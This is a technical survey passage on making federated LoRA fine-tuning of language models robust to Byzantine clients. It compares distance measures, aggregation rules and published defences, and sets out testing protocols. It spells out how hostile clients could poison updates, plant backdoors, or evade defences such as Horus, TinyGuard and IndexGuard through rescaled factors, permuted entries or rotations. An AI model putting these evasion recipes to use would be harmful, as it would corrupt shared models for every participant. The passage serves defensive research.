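A server needs comparable factors when it works with their individual entries, for example when it averages $B$ and $A$ separately, takes a median of each entry as in Bulyan's second stage, or sends the first few components of an adapter to clients with lower ranks. To make them comparable, it has to choose one standard factor pair for each product. The methods for doing this remove different parts of the gauge freedom, and some also discard information that Krum needs.

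### The balanced form

The SVD gives a natural standard form. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, compute it from the factors as follows:

1. Write $B=Q_BR_B$ and $A^\top=Q_AR_A$, where $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ have perpendicular columns of length 1 and $R_B$ and $R_A$ are $r\times r$ matrices. This is a thin QR decomposition.
2. Compute the SVD of the small matrix $R_BR_A^\top=U\Sigma V^\top$, with the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ in descending order.
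3. Replace the factors by

$$B^c=Q_BU\Sigma^{1/2},\qquad A^c=\Sigma^{1/2}V^\top Q_A^\top .$$

The product stays the same, and $(B^c)^\top B^c=A^c(A^c)^\top=\Sigma$, so the size of the update is split equally between the two factors. This removes all rescaling and most mixing. The decomposition takes on the order of $(p+q)r^2+r^3$ operations. In tests by Han and colleagues, it took a median of 0.78 milliseconds per factor pair, compared with 73 milliseconds for an SVD of the dense product.

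The signs remain free, as do rotations among equal singular values. For example, the one-by-one pairs $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are both balanced and have the same product, but the squared distance between them is $2^2+2^2=8$.

A sign convention makes the form unique but not stable. Suppose the server chooses the sign of each column of $U$ so that the entry with the largest absolute value is positive. The column $(0.71,-0.70)$ stays the same, while $(0.70,-0.71)$ becomes $(-0.70,0.71)$. The squared distance between the two columns rises from 0.0002 to about 4.

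Nearly equal singular values cause a similar jump. Suppose one client sends the product $\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ and another sends $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1.01\end{pmatrix}$. The squared distance between the products is only 0.0002. Sorting by singular value puts their components in opposite orders, so the squared distance between the balanced factors is 8.04, about 40,000 times as large. Such jumps spread honest clients apart and make Byzantine clients harder to distinguish from them. Krum should therefore not use distances between balanced factors, even though these factors depend only on the product.

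Using only the singular values avoids the arbitrary signs and rotations but loses the sign of the update, as *Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim et al., 2024) notes. The products $BA$ and $-BA$ have the same singular values, so if a Byzantine client submitted an honest update with its sign reversed, the distance between the two updates would be zero.

### Rotating factors towards a reference

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation that brings one matrix as close as possible to another. (In Greek myth, Procrustes forced travellers to fit his bed.) FedRot-LoRA, by Zhang and colleagues, aligns $A$ with the previous global factor in odd rounds and $B$ in even ones. In an odd round, it does the following for client $i$:

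1. Compute the $r\times r$ matrix $M=A_{\text{ref}}A_i^\top$ and its SVD, $M=U\Sigma V^\top$.
2. Set $R=VU^\top$. If this has determinant $-1$, reverse the direction with the smallest singular value so that $R$ is a proper rotation.
3. Replace $B_i$ by $B_iR$ and $A_i$ by $R^\top A_i$.

In an even round, $M=B_{\text{ref}}^\top B_i$ and the rest is the same. The computation takes on the order of $pr^2+r^3$ operations per client for a square $p\times p$ matrix. Because early references may be poor, Zhang and colleagues can also apply a partial rotation. They blend $R$ with the identity matrix, compute the blend's SVD $U\Sigma V^\top$, and use the nearest rotation, which is $UV^\top$ with the same determinant correction. The formula in their paper has $VU^\top$ instead, which is the inverse and so rotates the factors in the wrong direction.

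Aligning factors by rotation does not correct differences in scale. The pairs $(1,1)$ and $(3,1/3)$ have the same product, but their squared distance is still 4.44 after alignment. Zhang and colleagues avoid general invertible matrices because these can produce badly conditioned factors and give no closed-form solution. They also allow only proper rotations, which excludes a single sign change or a swap of two components, so their method changes nothing at rank one.

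Putterman and colleagues allow reflections and align both factors at once, using the SVD of $B_i^\top B_{\text{ref}}+A_iA_{\text{ref}}^\top$. With (1, 1) as the reference, this would fix the earlier five-client example, in which Krum on factors chose the attacker. The factors of clients 2 and 4 would change sign, and Krum would choose client 1, with a score of 2.5 against the attacker's 5.0. A client could still increase its distance from the others by rescaling its factors.

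Balancing the factors before aligning them removes both problems. For the two products with singular values 1.01 and 1, balancing the factors and aligning them with each other reduces the squared distance between the factors from 8.04 to about 0.0001. But aligning every pair of clients takes more computation than the trace formula, which gives the distance between products directly.

Aligning every client's factors with one reference takes less computation, but the reference must not come from a Byzantine client. Suppose two honest clients send rank-one updates with $B$ factors $(1,0.01)$ and $(1,-0.01)$, and the reference is $(0,1)$. If the server aligns the $B$ factors and allows reflections, it keeps the first and changes the second to $(-1,0.01)$. The two factors were nearly identical, but their squared distance is now 4. The products do not change, but any rule that works on the factors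 performs much worse.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) merges separately trained adapters and uses the one with the best validation performance as the reference. That is reasonable when one team trained all the adapters, but in a federation a hostile client could submit an update that does well on the validation data. The previous global factors are a safer reference if a robust rule produced them. In FedRot-LoRA, clients rotate their own factors, so a server that relies on the alignment has to repeat it.

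### Comparing subspaces

A different approach compares the spaces that the columns of $B$ span. The projector onto that space is

$$P=B(B^\top B)^{-1}B^\top .$$

*LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves that it is gauge-invariant by substituting $BQ$ for $B$, after which every $Q$ cancels. If $U_i$ is a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning client $i$'s columns, which a QR decomposition provides, then $P_i=U_iU_i^\top$ and

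$$\|P_i-P_j\|^2=r_i+r_j-2\|U_i^\top U_j\|^2 .$$

*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) uses a related similarity measure, $\|U_i^\top U_j\|^2/\min(r_i,r_j)$. It is 1 when one space contains the other and 0 when they are perpendicular. It also works for unequal ranks.

Projectors discard too much information for a security check. The updates $BA$, $-BA$ and $1000BA$ all have the same projector, as does any update with the same column space. Adding the projector for the rows of $A$ still leaves $r^2$ parameters undetermined, or 256 at rank 16. A Byzantine client can therefore copy an honest client's subspaces and send an enormous update in the opposite direction without increasing its projector distance to the honest clients.

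GLoRA, the system by Chen and colleagues that tests its server rule for gauge invariance, uses projectors to find a common subspace and not to judge clients. It averages the clients' projectors and keeps the $R$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, in a matrix $U_{\text{ref}}$. Client $i$'s coordinates in that subspace are

$$Z_i=U_{\text{ref}}^\top B_iA_i .$$

The distance $\|Z_i-Z_j\|$ measures the part of the product difference that lies in the subspace. It equals the full product distance if $R$ is large enough to include every client's columns, and the sum of the clients' ranks is always large enough. With a smaller $R$, the distance leaves out changes outside the subspace, but those changes never reach the model if the server also aggregates only the coordinates.

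Choosing the subspace is the more serious weakness, because a client with a tiny update has as much influence as one with a large update. Suppose eight of ten clients are honest, with rank-16 updates in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and the two Byzantine clients share a 16-dimensional subspace perpendicular to all of these. With equal weights, the average projector has an eigenvalue of 0.2 in the Byzantine directions and 0.1 in the honest ones. If $R=16$, the server keeps only the Byzantine subspace and projects every honest update to zero. In practice, honest clients share some directions, which makes the attack harder, but averaging projectors does not prevent it. The server should select clients by product distance before it builds the subspace.

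### Freezing one factor

Gauge freedom disappears if every client uses the same fixed $A$ with independent rows. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. FFA-LoRA freezes $A$ throughout training. RoLoRA, the method the paper introduces, freezes $A$ in odd rounds and $B$ in even ones.

With a shared $A$, the squared distance between two products is

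$$\|(B_i-B_j)A\|^2=\operatorname{tr}\bigl[(B_i-B_j)\,AA^\top(B_i-B_j)^\top\bigr].$$

This equals $\|B_i-B_j\|^2$ for all updates only if $AA^\top$ is the identity matrix, that is, if the rows of $A$ are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1). If the rows are perpendicular but have lengths 1 and 10, a change to the second column of $B$ has ten times as much effect on the product as the same change to the first. If the server compares only the $B$ matrices, an attacker would put its changes in the second column.

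The server can avoid this by making the rows of $A$ orthonormal before training starts. Krum can then treat each $B$ as an ordinary vector, and a comparison takes 65,536 multiplications instead of 2.1 million. If $A$ is already set and its rows aren't orthonormal, the server can find a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top=AA^\top$ and compare the matrices $B_iL$.

RoLoRA needs the same correction in even rounds, when the frozen $B$ has been trained and its columns are generally not orthonormal. The server has to weight differences in $A$ by $B^\top B$. In both methods, the server should use its own copy of the frozen factor, so that a Byzantine client gains nothing by sending a different one. However, honest clients can change only one factor in a round, which limits what they can learn.

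*Making LoRA Identifiable* (2026) studies a single model that learns tasks one after another. It trains $A$ but keeps its rows orthonormal. This constraint still allows rotations, so the method has to align the $B$ matrices before combining them.

### Gram matrices and shared bases

Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *FLoRG*, replace the two factors with one trainable matrix. The change to the model is

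$$\Delta W=L\,A^\top A\,R,$$

where $L$ and $R$ are fixed matrices that all clients share. The columns of $L$ and the rows of $R$ are orthonormal, so multiplying by them does not change distances. The matrix $A^\top A$ is the Gram matrix of $A$, the table of inner products between its columns. The squared distance between two updates is

$$\|A_iA_i^\top\|^2+\|A_jA_j^\top\|^2-2\|A_iA_j^\top\|^2,$$

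which needs only one new $r\times r$ matrix per pair, half as many as the trace formula. Clients can no longer rescale one factor against another, and rotations and reflections of $A$ cancel.

The server still needs a standard $A$ to send out for the next round. Meng and colleagues average the Gram matrices, factorise the result and align it with the previous $A$. They write that the alignment leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. That is possible only if the averaged matrix has rank at most $r$, but an average over several clients usually has a higher rank, so the server has to discard part of it.

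In *Align Before Aggregation*, Qiao, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose FedAbA for clients with different ranks. Their server extracts an orthonormal basis from each client's $A$, rotates it towards a shared reference basis, and replaces it with the reference while keeping the rotated coefficients. They point out that rotation alone would leave each client's product, and therefore the average of the products, unchanged. Replacing the basis changes the update, so distances computed after this step are no longer distances between the updates the clients sent.

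The size of the change depends on the consistency score $c$, the average cosine of the angles between the client's basis and the reference. Qiao and colleagues bound the change by a constant times $\sqrt{2r(1-c)}$. At $c=0.5$ the bound equals the largest norm an update with the same largest singular value can have, so it permits a change as large as the update. In their test with eight clients, many scores fell below 0.5 when ranks differed greatly.

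FedAbA also weights each client by its consistency score times its amount of data. A Byzantine client receives the reference basis from the server and can get a perfect score by copying it, while honest clients lose weight as their bases drift during training. The space that the reference basis spans is fixed after a few initial rounds of ordinary aggregation, so an attacker who takes part in those rounds can influence every later one.

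After each round, FedAbA fixes the gauge of the global factors by matching components with nearly equal singular values to their predecessors and choosing their signs. This undoes swaps and sign changes, but not a 45-degree rotation among these components, which leaves each new component equally close to two old ones.

### The distances compared

The trace formula is the best default for selecting clients with Krum or MultiKrum, because it uses exactly the change that each client proposes. If the restriction on training is acceptable, a frozen $A$ with orthonormal rows gives the same distance with less computation. The other methods are useful for storing, averaging or redistributing factors after the server has selected the clients. The table gives the number of multiplications for one 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, where "Preparation" means computation of order $(p+q)r^2$ per client.

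| Method | Gauge changes that leave the distance unchanged | Cost | Weakness under Byzantine clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | None, unless all clients make the same rotation | 131,072 per pair | Honest clients with equal updates can look far apart |
| Products (trace formula) | All | 2.1 million per pair | Harm can hide within the honest spread |
| Balanced SVD factors | All except sign changes and rotations among equal singular values | Preparation, then 131,072 per pair | Near-equal singular values scatter honest clients |
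| Procrustes alignment | Rotations | Preparation, then 131,072 per pair | Needs a trusted reference; clients can rescale |
| Column-space projectors | All | Preparation, then 1.05 million per pair | Reversed or enlarged updates look identical |
| Frozen $A$ with orthonormal rows | None remain | 65,536 per pair | As for products |
| Gram matrices (FLoRG) | All that remain: rotations and reflections | 1.05 million per pair | As for products |
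| Reference-basis reconstruction (FedAbA) | All | Preparation, then 65,536 per pair | Attackers can copy the reference; the method alters honest updates |

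## Combining and testing the selected LoRA updates

After the server chooses which clients to trust, it must combine their LoRA factors into one adapter for the next round, and a mistake in this step can undo the benefit of a correct selection.

### Krum: one client's factors

Krum selects a single client's update, so the server uses that client's factors $B$ and $A$ as the new global factors without averaging. The product is then exact and the rank stays at $r$. This assumes a step size $\gamma$ of 1. With any other step size, the new adapter is a mixture of the old product and the selected client's, and its rank can rise to $2r$.

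The server should still put the selected pair of factors into balanced form before sending it out. Suppose every honest client proposes a change of 1 and a Byzantine client sends the one-by-one factors (1000, 0.001). Their product is also 1, so the Byzantine update ties with the others and may be selected. If it is, the model is unharmed in that round, but every client starts the next round from the attacker's pair. A gradient step changes the product of factors $(a, b)$ in proportion to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for (1, 1) and about a million for the attacker's pair. The same step therefore moves the model about 500,000 times as far, and training breaks down. Distances between products cannot detect this attack, but rebalancing removes it without changing the product.

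### Why MultiKrum must average products

MultiKrum needs the average of $m$ products. It is tempting to average the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately, because the result has the right shape and rank. For two clients, the error formula from the FedRot-LoRA tests reduces to

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2}-\frac{B_1A_1+B_2A_2}{2}=-\frac14(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2).$$

The update can even vanish, as in the earlier example where the factors of four honest clients averaged to (0, 0).

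An attacker can exploit this even if the server selects clients by product distance. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 1) and a Byzantine client sends (−1000, −0.001). All four products equal 1, so all the distances are zero and the attacker passes the selection. The averages of the factors are −249.25 and about 0.75, and their product is about −187. The attacker can make the error arbitrarily large by choosing a more extreme scale, so a server that selects on products and then averages factors has no robustness guarantee.

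### Stacking and truncating

The server can write the exact average as a product of two larger factors, by placing the $B$ matrices side by side and the $A$ matrices on top of each other:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m B_iA_i=\frac1m\begin{bmatrix}B_1&B_2&\cdots&B_m\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}A_1\\A_2\\\vdots\\A_m\end{bmatrix}.$$

If clients use different scale factors, the server multiplies each $B_i$ by that client's factor. Stacking is exact and works for unequal ranks, but the rank of the result can reach $mr$, which is 256 for 16 selected clients at rank 16. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, the stacked factors then hold 2.1 million numbers, 16 times as many as one client's pair, and take 3.4 seconds rather than 0.2 to download at 10 megabits per second. With 128 selected clients, they would hold as many numbers as the full matrix.

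Some systems accept extra traffic. FLoRA lets the effective rank grow, and FedEx-LoRA sends high-rank corrections along with the adapter. Zhang and colleagues, who developed FedRot-LoRA, object that this traffic undermines the reason for using LoRA on slow connections.

The alternative is to cut the average back to rank $r$. The server computes the SVD of the stacked product and keeps the $r$ largest singular values. It can do this from the stacked factors with the same two QR decompositions as for the balanced form, followed by an SVD of an $mr\times mr$ matrix, so it never has to build the dense product. The result is the closest matrix of rank $r$ to the average, and its distance from the average is

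$$T=\sqrt{\sigma_{r+1}^2+\sigma_{r+2}^2+\cdots},$$

where the $\sigma_j$ are the singular values in descending order.

Truncation tends to remove whatever only a few clients contribute. Suppose six adult hospitals each send the rank-one update $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ and four children's hospitals each send $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$. Their average has 0.6 and 0.4 on the diagonal. Truncating it to rank one keeps the 0.6 and removes the 0.4, so the children's hospitals have no influence on the model even though the server selected all of them.

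### The total error

Let $\bar W$ be the average of the selected products, $W_r$ its truncated version, and $V_H$ the honest spread measured on products. Going from $W_r$ to the honest average $\bar u_H$ by way of $\bar W$ gives

$$\|W_r-\bar u_H\|\ \le\ \|W_r-\bar W\|+\|\bar W-\bar u_H\|\ \le\ T+\sqrt{\kappa V_H},$$

where $\kappa$ is the bound on the selection rule's robustness coefficient. The server can compute $T$ in every round, but not $V_H$.

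Attackers cannot make $T$ arbitrarily large. Every selected product has rank at most $r$, and $W_r$ is the closest such matrix to $\bar W$, so $T$ is at most the distance from $\bar W$ to the nearest selected product. $T^2$ is therefore no larger than the mean squared distance of the selected products from their own average. The proof of Krum's bound also limits this quantity. With 20 clients, $f=4$ and $m=16$, it is at most $7.77\,V_H$. Adding MultiKrum's own error gives

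$$\|W_r-\bar u_H\|^2\le\bigl(\sqrt{7.77}+\sqrt{4.43}\bigr)^2V_H\approx23.9\,V_H .$$

MultiKrum with truncation is still formally robust, but its proven bound is three times Krum's bound of 7.77, and Krum needs no truncation. This worst case is pessimistic. If $T$ is small in practice, MultiKrum keeps nearly all of its advantage, so an operator should record $T$ in every round.

### Why Bulyan suits low-rank updates badly

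Bulyan's first stage can use product distances, but its second stage works entry by entry. If the server applies the second stage to the factors, the result depends on each client's gauge. For this reason, the median of the factors in the earlier five-client example gave a change with the wrong sign.

Applying the second stage to the dense products removes the dependence on the gauge but can destroy the low rank. Suppose the server has selected three updates, none with a rank above one:

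$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&\frac12&\frac14\\2&1&\frac12\\4&2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The median of each entry gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\frac12&\frac14\\1&1&\frac12\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has determinant $\frac14$ and therefore full rank. The same pattern gives a matrix of full rank at any size, so three rank-one updates to a 4096 by 4096 matrix can have a median of rank 4096. The average of the three matrices above has rank two. With seven clients and $f=1$, one published version of Bulyan returns exactly such a median of three.

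The server would then have to send a dense matrix or truncate it. Truncation undermines Bulyan's per-coordinate error bound because the whole truncation error can fall on one entry. Bulyan works if all clients share a frozen $A$ with orthonormal rows. The server then applies both stages to the $B$ matrices, and the result keeps rank $r$, but the bound applies only to the entries of $B$, not to those of the full weight matrix.

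The table compares the options for one 4096 by 4096 matrix, 16 selected clients and rank 16.

| Way of combining | Error relative to the selected average | Highest rank | Numbers to send | Depends on the clients' gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum's winner, rebalanced | No averaging | 16 | 131,072 | No |
| Separate averages of $B$ and $A$ | Unlimited | 16 | 131,072 | Yes |
| Stacked factors | None | 256 | 2.1 million | No |
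| Stacked, then truncated | $T$ | 16 | 131,072 | No |
| Average of $B$ with a frozen $A$ | None | 16 | 65,536 | No gauge freedom remains |
| Bulyan's second stage on factors | Unlimited | 16 | 131,072 | Yes |
| Bulyan's second stage on products | Does not aim at the average | 4,096 | 16.8 million | No |

For MultiKrum, stacking followed by truncation is the natural default. If downloads are cheap, the server can skip the truncation.

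### How much careful averaging helps without attackers

GLoRA, by Chen and colleagues, is similar to stacking and truncating but requires less computation. It projects the updates onto a common subspace, which gives the exact average if the subspace is large enough. On the SST-2 task, its server took between 2.2 and 8.3 seconds, depending on its settings, while FlexLoRA, which builds the dense average and truncates it, took 70.7 seconds.

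With equal ranks, exact averaging alone gained less than GLoRA's 0.9 points. In the same tests, FedEx-LoRA beat separate averaging of the factors by a mean of 0.3 points across five GLUE scores when the clients' labels differed strongly, and by 0.01 points when they differed less. GLoRA's lead grew to about 1.6 points on two language models with seven and nine billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also tested clients with unequal ranks. For GLUE, half of the 50 clients took part in each round. For SuperNI, a collection of language tasks, each of the 50 clients had a different task, and 10% took part in each of 30 rounds. HetLoRA is an earlier method for unequal ranks. The GLUE rows give accuracy in percent, and the SuperNI rows ROUGE-L, a score for how closely generated text matches a reference.

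| Test and distribution of ranks | HetLoRA | FlexLoRA | GLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, normal | 87.6 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| GLUE, uniform | 86.6 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| GLUE, heavy-tailed | 87.9 | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| SuperNI, normal | 50.3 | 48.7 | 52.3 |
| SuperNI, uniform | 48.6 | 42.5 | 49.6 |
| SuperNI, heavy-tailed | 49.5 | 44.1 | 50.4 |

FlexLoRA came last every time, although it averages products and then makes the best possible truncation, so a smaller error in the average does not necessarily lead to a better model. In the uniform GLUE setting, removing GLoRA's choice of components for each client lowered scores by only 0.3 to 0.7 points on the three tasks tested, which leaves much of the gap unexplained.

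Choosing components for each client means that clients no longer start from the same product. Their starting products therefore do not cancel when a server running Krum subtracts one client's product from another's, so the server has to subtract each client's own starting product first.

Zhang and colleagues compared FedRot-LoRA, which rotates the factors before averaging them, with averaging the factors separately without rotation, FFA-LoRA (which freezes $A$) and RoLoRA (which alternates between training $A$ and $B$). They used RoBERTa-large for five GLUE tasks and Llama 3 8B for mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval), with three random seeds each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

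| Test | Separate averages | Frozen $A$ | Alternating | FedRot-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, 3 clients | 87.1 | 84.5 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| GLUE, 10 clients | 83.6 | 82.6 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 43.6 | 34.4 | 44.4 |
| HumanEval | 28.8 | 38.5 | 29.5 | 40.9 |

With three clients, about two thirds of FedRot-LoRA's lead over separate averaging comes from one task, QQP, where separate averaging varied by about ten points between seeds. The 12-point gain on HumanEval is stronger evidence for the method. Freezing $A$, which makes both distances and averages simple, did poorly on GLUE but came second on both generation tasks. An operator who wants to use Krum on a generative model should therefore try freezing $A$ before building anything more complicated.

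GLoRA and FedRot-LoRA average the updates from all clients, so one attacker can control the result and neither method is Byzantine-robust. They are candidates for combining the updates after selection, but these accuracies come from tests without attackers.

### Defences tested on LoRA updates under attack

Most recent defences for LoRA updates inspect the factors. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced Horus, which scores each client by the singular values of its $A$ matrix and averages the factors of the clients that pass. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested it against six attacks, training image classifiers of two architectures with ten clients per round, two of them hostile.

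*TinyGuard* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and Aghapour, 2026) summarises each client's update with a short list of statistics, such as its norm, its skewness and the share of entries near zero. The server removes clients whose statistics are unusual and averages the remaining updates. In the LoRA test, 50 clients, ten of them Byzantine, fine-tuned a small vision model on clothing images. TinyGuard computed its statistics directly from the clients' adapter updates, without multiplying the factors together.

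*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a third defence, which compares products. It subtracts the global product from each client's product and feeds the result to a neural network to find groups of related updates. Clients that fit poorly into these groups get less weight. The tests used two small language models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, to sort news articles and questions by topic.

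The table compares the percent accuracy of Krum, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean with that of each new defence. The Horus rows are for CIFAR-10 in the setting where clients' data were most similar, and the hypergraph rows are averages over 50 rounds.

| Test | Krum | MultiKrum | Trimmed mean | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horus, mean of six attacks | 37.7 | 39.5 | 40.3 | 51.0 |
| Horus, worst attack | 32.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 | 46.3 |
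| TinyGuard, mean of four attacks | 63.5 | not tested | 70.4 | 69.9 |
| TinyGuard, worst attack | 56.2 | not tested | 68.5 | 67.8 |
| Hypergraph, news, Qwen | not tested | 85.7 | not tested | 89.0 |
| Hypergraph, news, Llama | not tested | 89.2 | not tested | 91.4 |
| Hypergraph, questions, Qwen | not tested | 54.1 | not tested | 61.1 |
| Hypergraph, questions, Llama | not tested | 62.5 | not tested | 66.5 |

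Krum-type rules performed poorly in all of these tests. MultiKrum ranked last of four methods in every hypergraph test, and Krum scored about seven points below the trimmed mean in the TinyGuard test. Bulyan averaged 41.2% in the Horus tests, but those tests used ten clients and two attackers, and Bulyan requires at least 11 clients when there are two attackers.

These results provide little evidence about how Krum performs on LoRA products. In the Horus tests, the server padded client models with zeros to a common shape before applying the baselines, so Krum measured distances between models with two different architectures. TinyGuard's baselines received adapter parameters. Li and colleagues describe MultiKrum as using Euclidean distances between updates in parameter space, but those updates could be factors or products.

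The new defences also have weaknesses that their tests did not cover. Horus removes clients whose score lies above the 95th percentile. With ten clients, only the highest score can exceed that threshold, so at least one of the two attackers stays in every round. The singular values of $A$ also depend on how the product $BA$ is factored. An attacker can choose any product of rank $r$ and factor it so that $A$ has ordinary singular values and $B$ contains the rest of the update.

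Mahdavi and colleagues argue that attackers cannot be both stealthy and effective against TinyGuard, because an attack they built by numerical optimisation reached a cosine similarity of at most 0.33 with its target direction. But rearranging the entries within a layer changes none of TinyGuard's statistics. An attacker can train honestly, then reorder each layer's entries so that the largest is where the target has its largest, the second largest is where the target has its second largest, and so on. The result keeps the statistics of an honest update and, if both sets of entries have roughly bell-shaped distributions, points almost exactly in the target direction.

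The hypergraph method correctly compares the products of the LoRA factors, but then averages the factors separately. Its threat model limits how far an attacker's product can be from the global product but does not otherwise constrain the factors. An attacker could therefore copy an honest client's product and send it as an extreme factor pair, like (−1000, −0.001) above.

### Backdoors and unusual similarity

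Krum treats similarity to other clients as a good sign. IndexGuard, from Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, treats too much of it as a warning. The idea is that clients who plant the same backdoor change the same few parameters, while honest clients with different data vary more. The procedure is as follows:

1. Each client lists the positions of the $K$ entries of its LoRA factors that changed most, and sends only this list.
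2. The server computes the overlap between every two lists and groups similar clients.
3. It excludes any group, other than the largest, whose members overlap unusually strongly.
4. The remaining clients send their updates through secure aggregation, so the server never sees individual values.

Their first experiment shows why a separate defence is needed. Two of the ten clients were attackers, and each poisoned only 5% of its data. The backdoor's success rate still approached 100%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed largely stable, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the attack.

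In the detection tests, six of 30 clients were hostile. Across four kinds of trigger, IndexGuard correctly classified 98.2% to 100% of clients on a news dataset and 99.3% to 100% on a film review dataset. In full training runs it kept the backdoor's success rate low, but accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 92.1% to 89.5% in one case and from 69.0% to 65.1% in another. Dogani and colleagues compared its detection rates with those of detectors for centralised training, so the comparison doesn't show how Krum would have performed.

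The lists refer to entries of the factors, so they also depend on the choice of factorisation. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge that the same product has many factorisations and rely on every client starting from the same adapter. Attackers could each apply a different rotation to their factors before listing the largest changes. Their lists would then overlap less, and the server would have no unusually similar group to exclude. If the server averages products, the rotations would leave the backdoor intact.

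None of these comparisons changes only the distance, from factors to products, while keeping the rule and the attack the same. The case for product distances under attack therefore rests on the algebra and on tests without attackers. An operator can run the missing comparison on a particular system.

### Testing for gauge invariance

The first test needs no training and checks whether the server's output depends on how clients write their updates. It applies Chen and colleagues' definition of gauge invariance directly:

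1. Save the factor pairs from one round with honest clients, in double precision.
2. For each client, draw a separate random invertible matrix $Q_i$ and replace $B_i$ by $B_iQ_i$ and $A_i$ by $Q_i^{-1}A_i$. A rotation, followed by scale factors between 0.1 and 10 and another rotation, gives a general $Q_i$ without large rounding errors.
3. Run the whole procedure, selection and combination, on the original and the rewritten factors.
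4. Check that the server selects the same clients and that the products of the two outputs agree up to rounding.
5. Repeat with new random matrices, and then with simulated attackers among the clients.

Each client needs its own $Q_i$, because using the same rotation for all clients leaves even the distances between raw factors unchanged. The last check compares the products of the factors because two correct outputs may have factors that differ in sign.

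If the selection changes during the test, the server is measuring something that depends on the factors. If only the output changes, the fault is in how the server combines the selected updates. Testing rotations and rescaling separately narrows down the cause further. For example, a server that aligns factors by rotation can pass the rotation test and fail the rescaling test.

Passing the test shows only that the clients' choice of factors does not affect the result. The plain average of the products also passes, even though one attacker can control it.

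### Testing accuracy and robustness

The remaining tests require training. To compare the distances fairly, the operator should run the same rule twice, once with distances between the LoRA factors and once with distances between their products, and average the products in both runs. Otherwise a difference in accuracy could come from the averaging rather than the distance.

The runs should vary four things:

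- **The attack.** One set of runs should have no attacker and include the plain average of the products as a baseline, with accuracy broken down by group of clients. The attacks should include a reversed update, small shifts that stay within the honest spread, a backdoor, and an honest product written as an extreme factor pair.
- **The setting $f$.** It should sometimes be below and sometimes above the true number of attackers. With 20 clients and four attackers, values of 2, 4 and 8 cover both mistakes.
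- **Heterogeneity.** Under the Fang attack on CIFAR-10, Horus dropped from 48.4% to 35.0% between the most similar and the most different client data, so a result at one level says little about another.
- **The random seed.** Some differences between methods are smaller than the variation between runs.

Testing every combination of two distances, three values of $f$, three levels of heterogeneity, five attack conditions (four attacks and a no-attack baseline) and three seeds takes 270 runs. A small model is enough to find the worst combinations, which the operator can then repeat on the real model.

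For each rule, the operator should report the success rate of any backdoor and the accuracy after the last round under the attack that lowered it most, because an attacker who knows which rule the server uses will choose that attack. Ranking rules by their average accuracy across attacks can produce a different order. In the Horus tests, the trimmed mean had a higher average accuracy than MultiKrum (40.3% compared with 39.5%) but a lower worst-case accuracy (34.8% compared with 36.4%).
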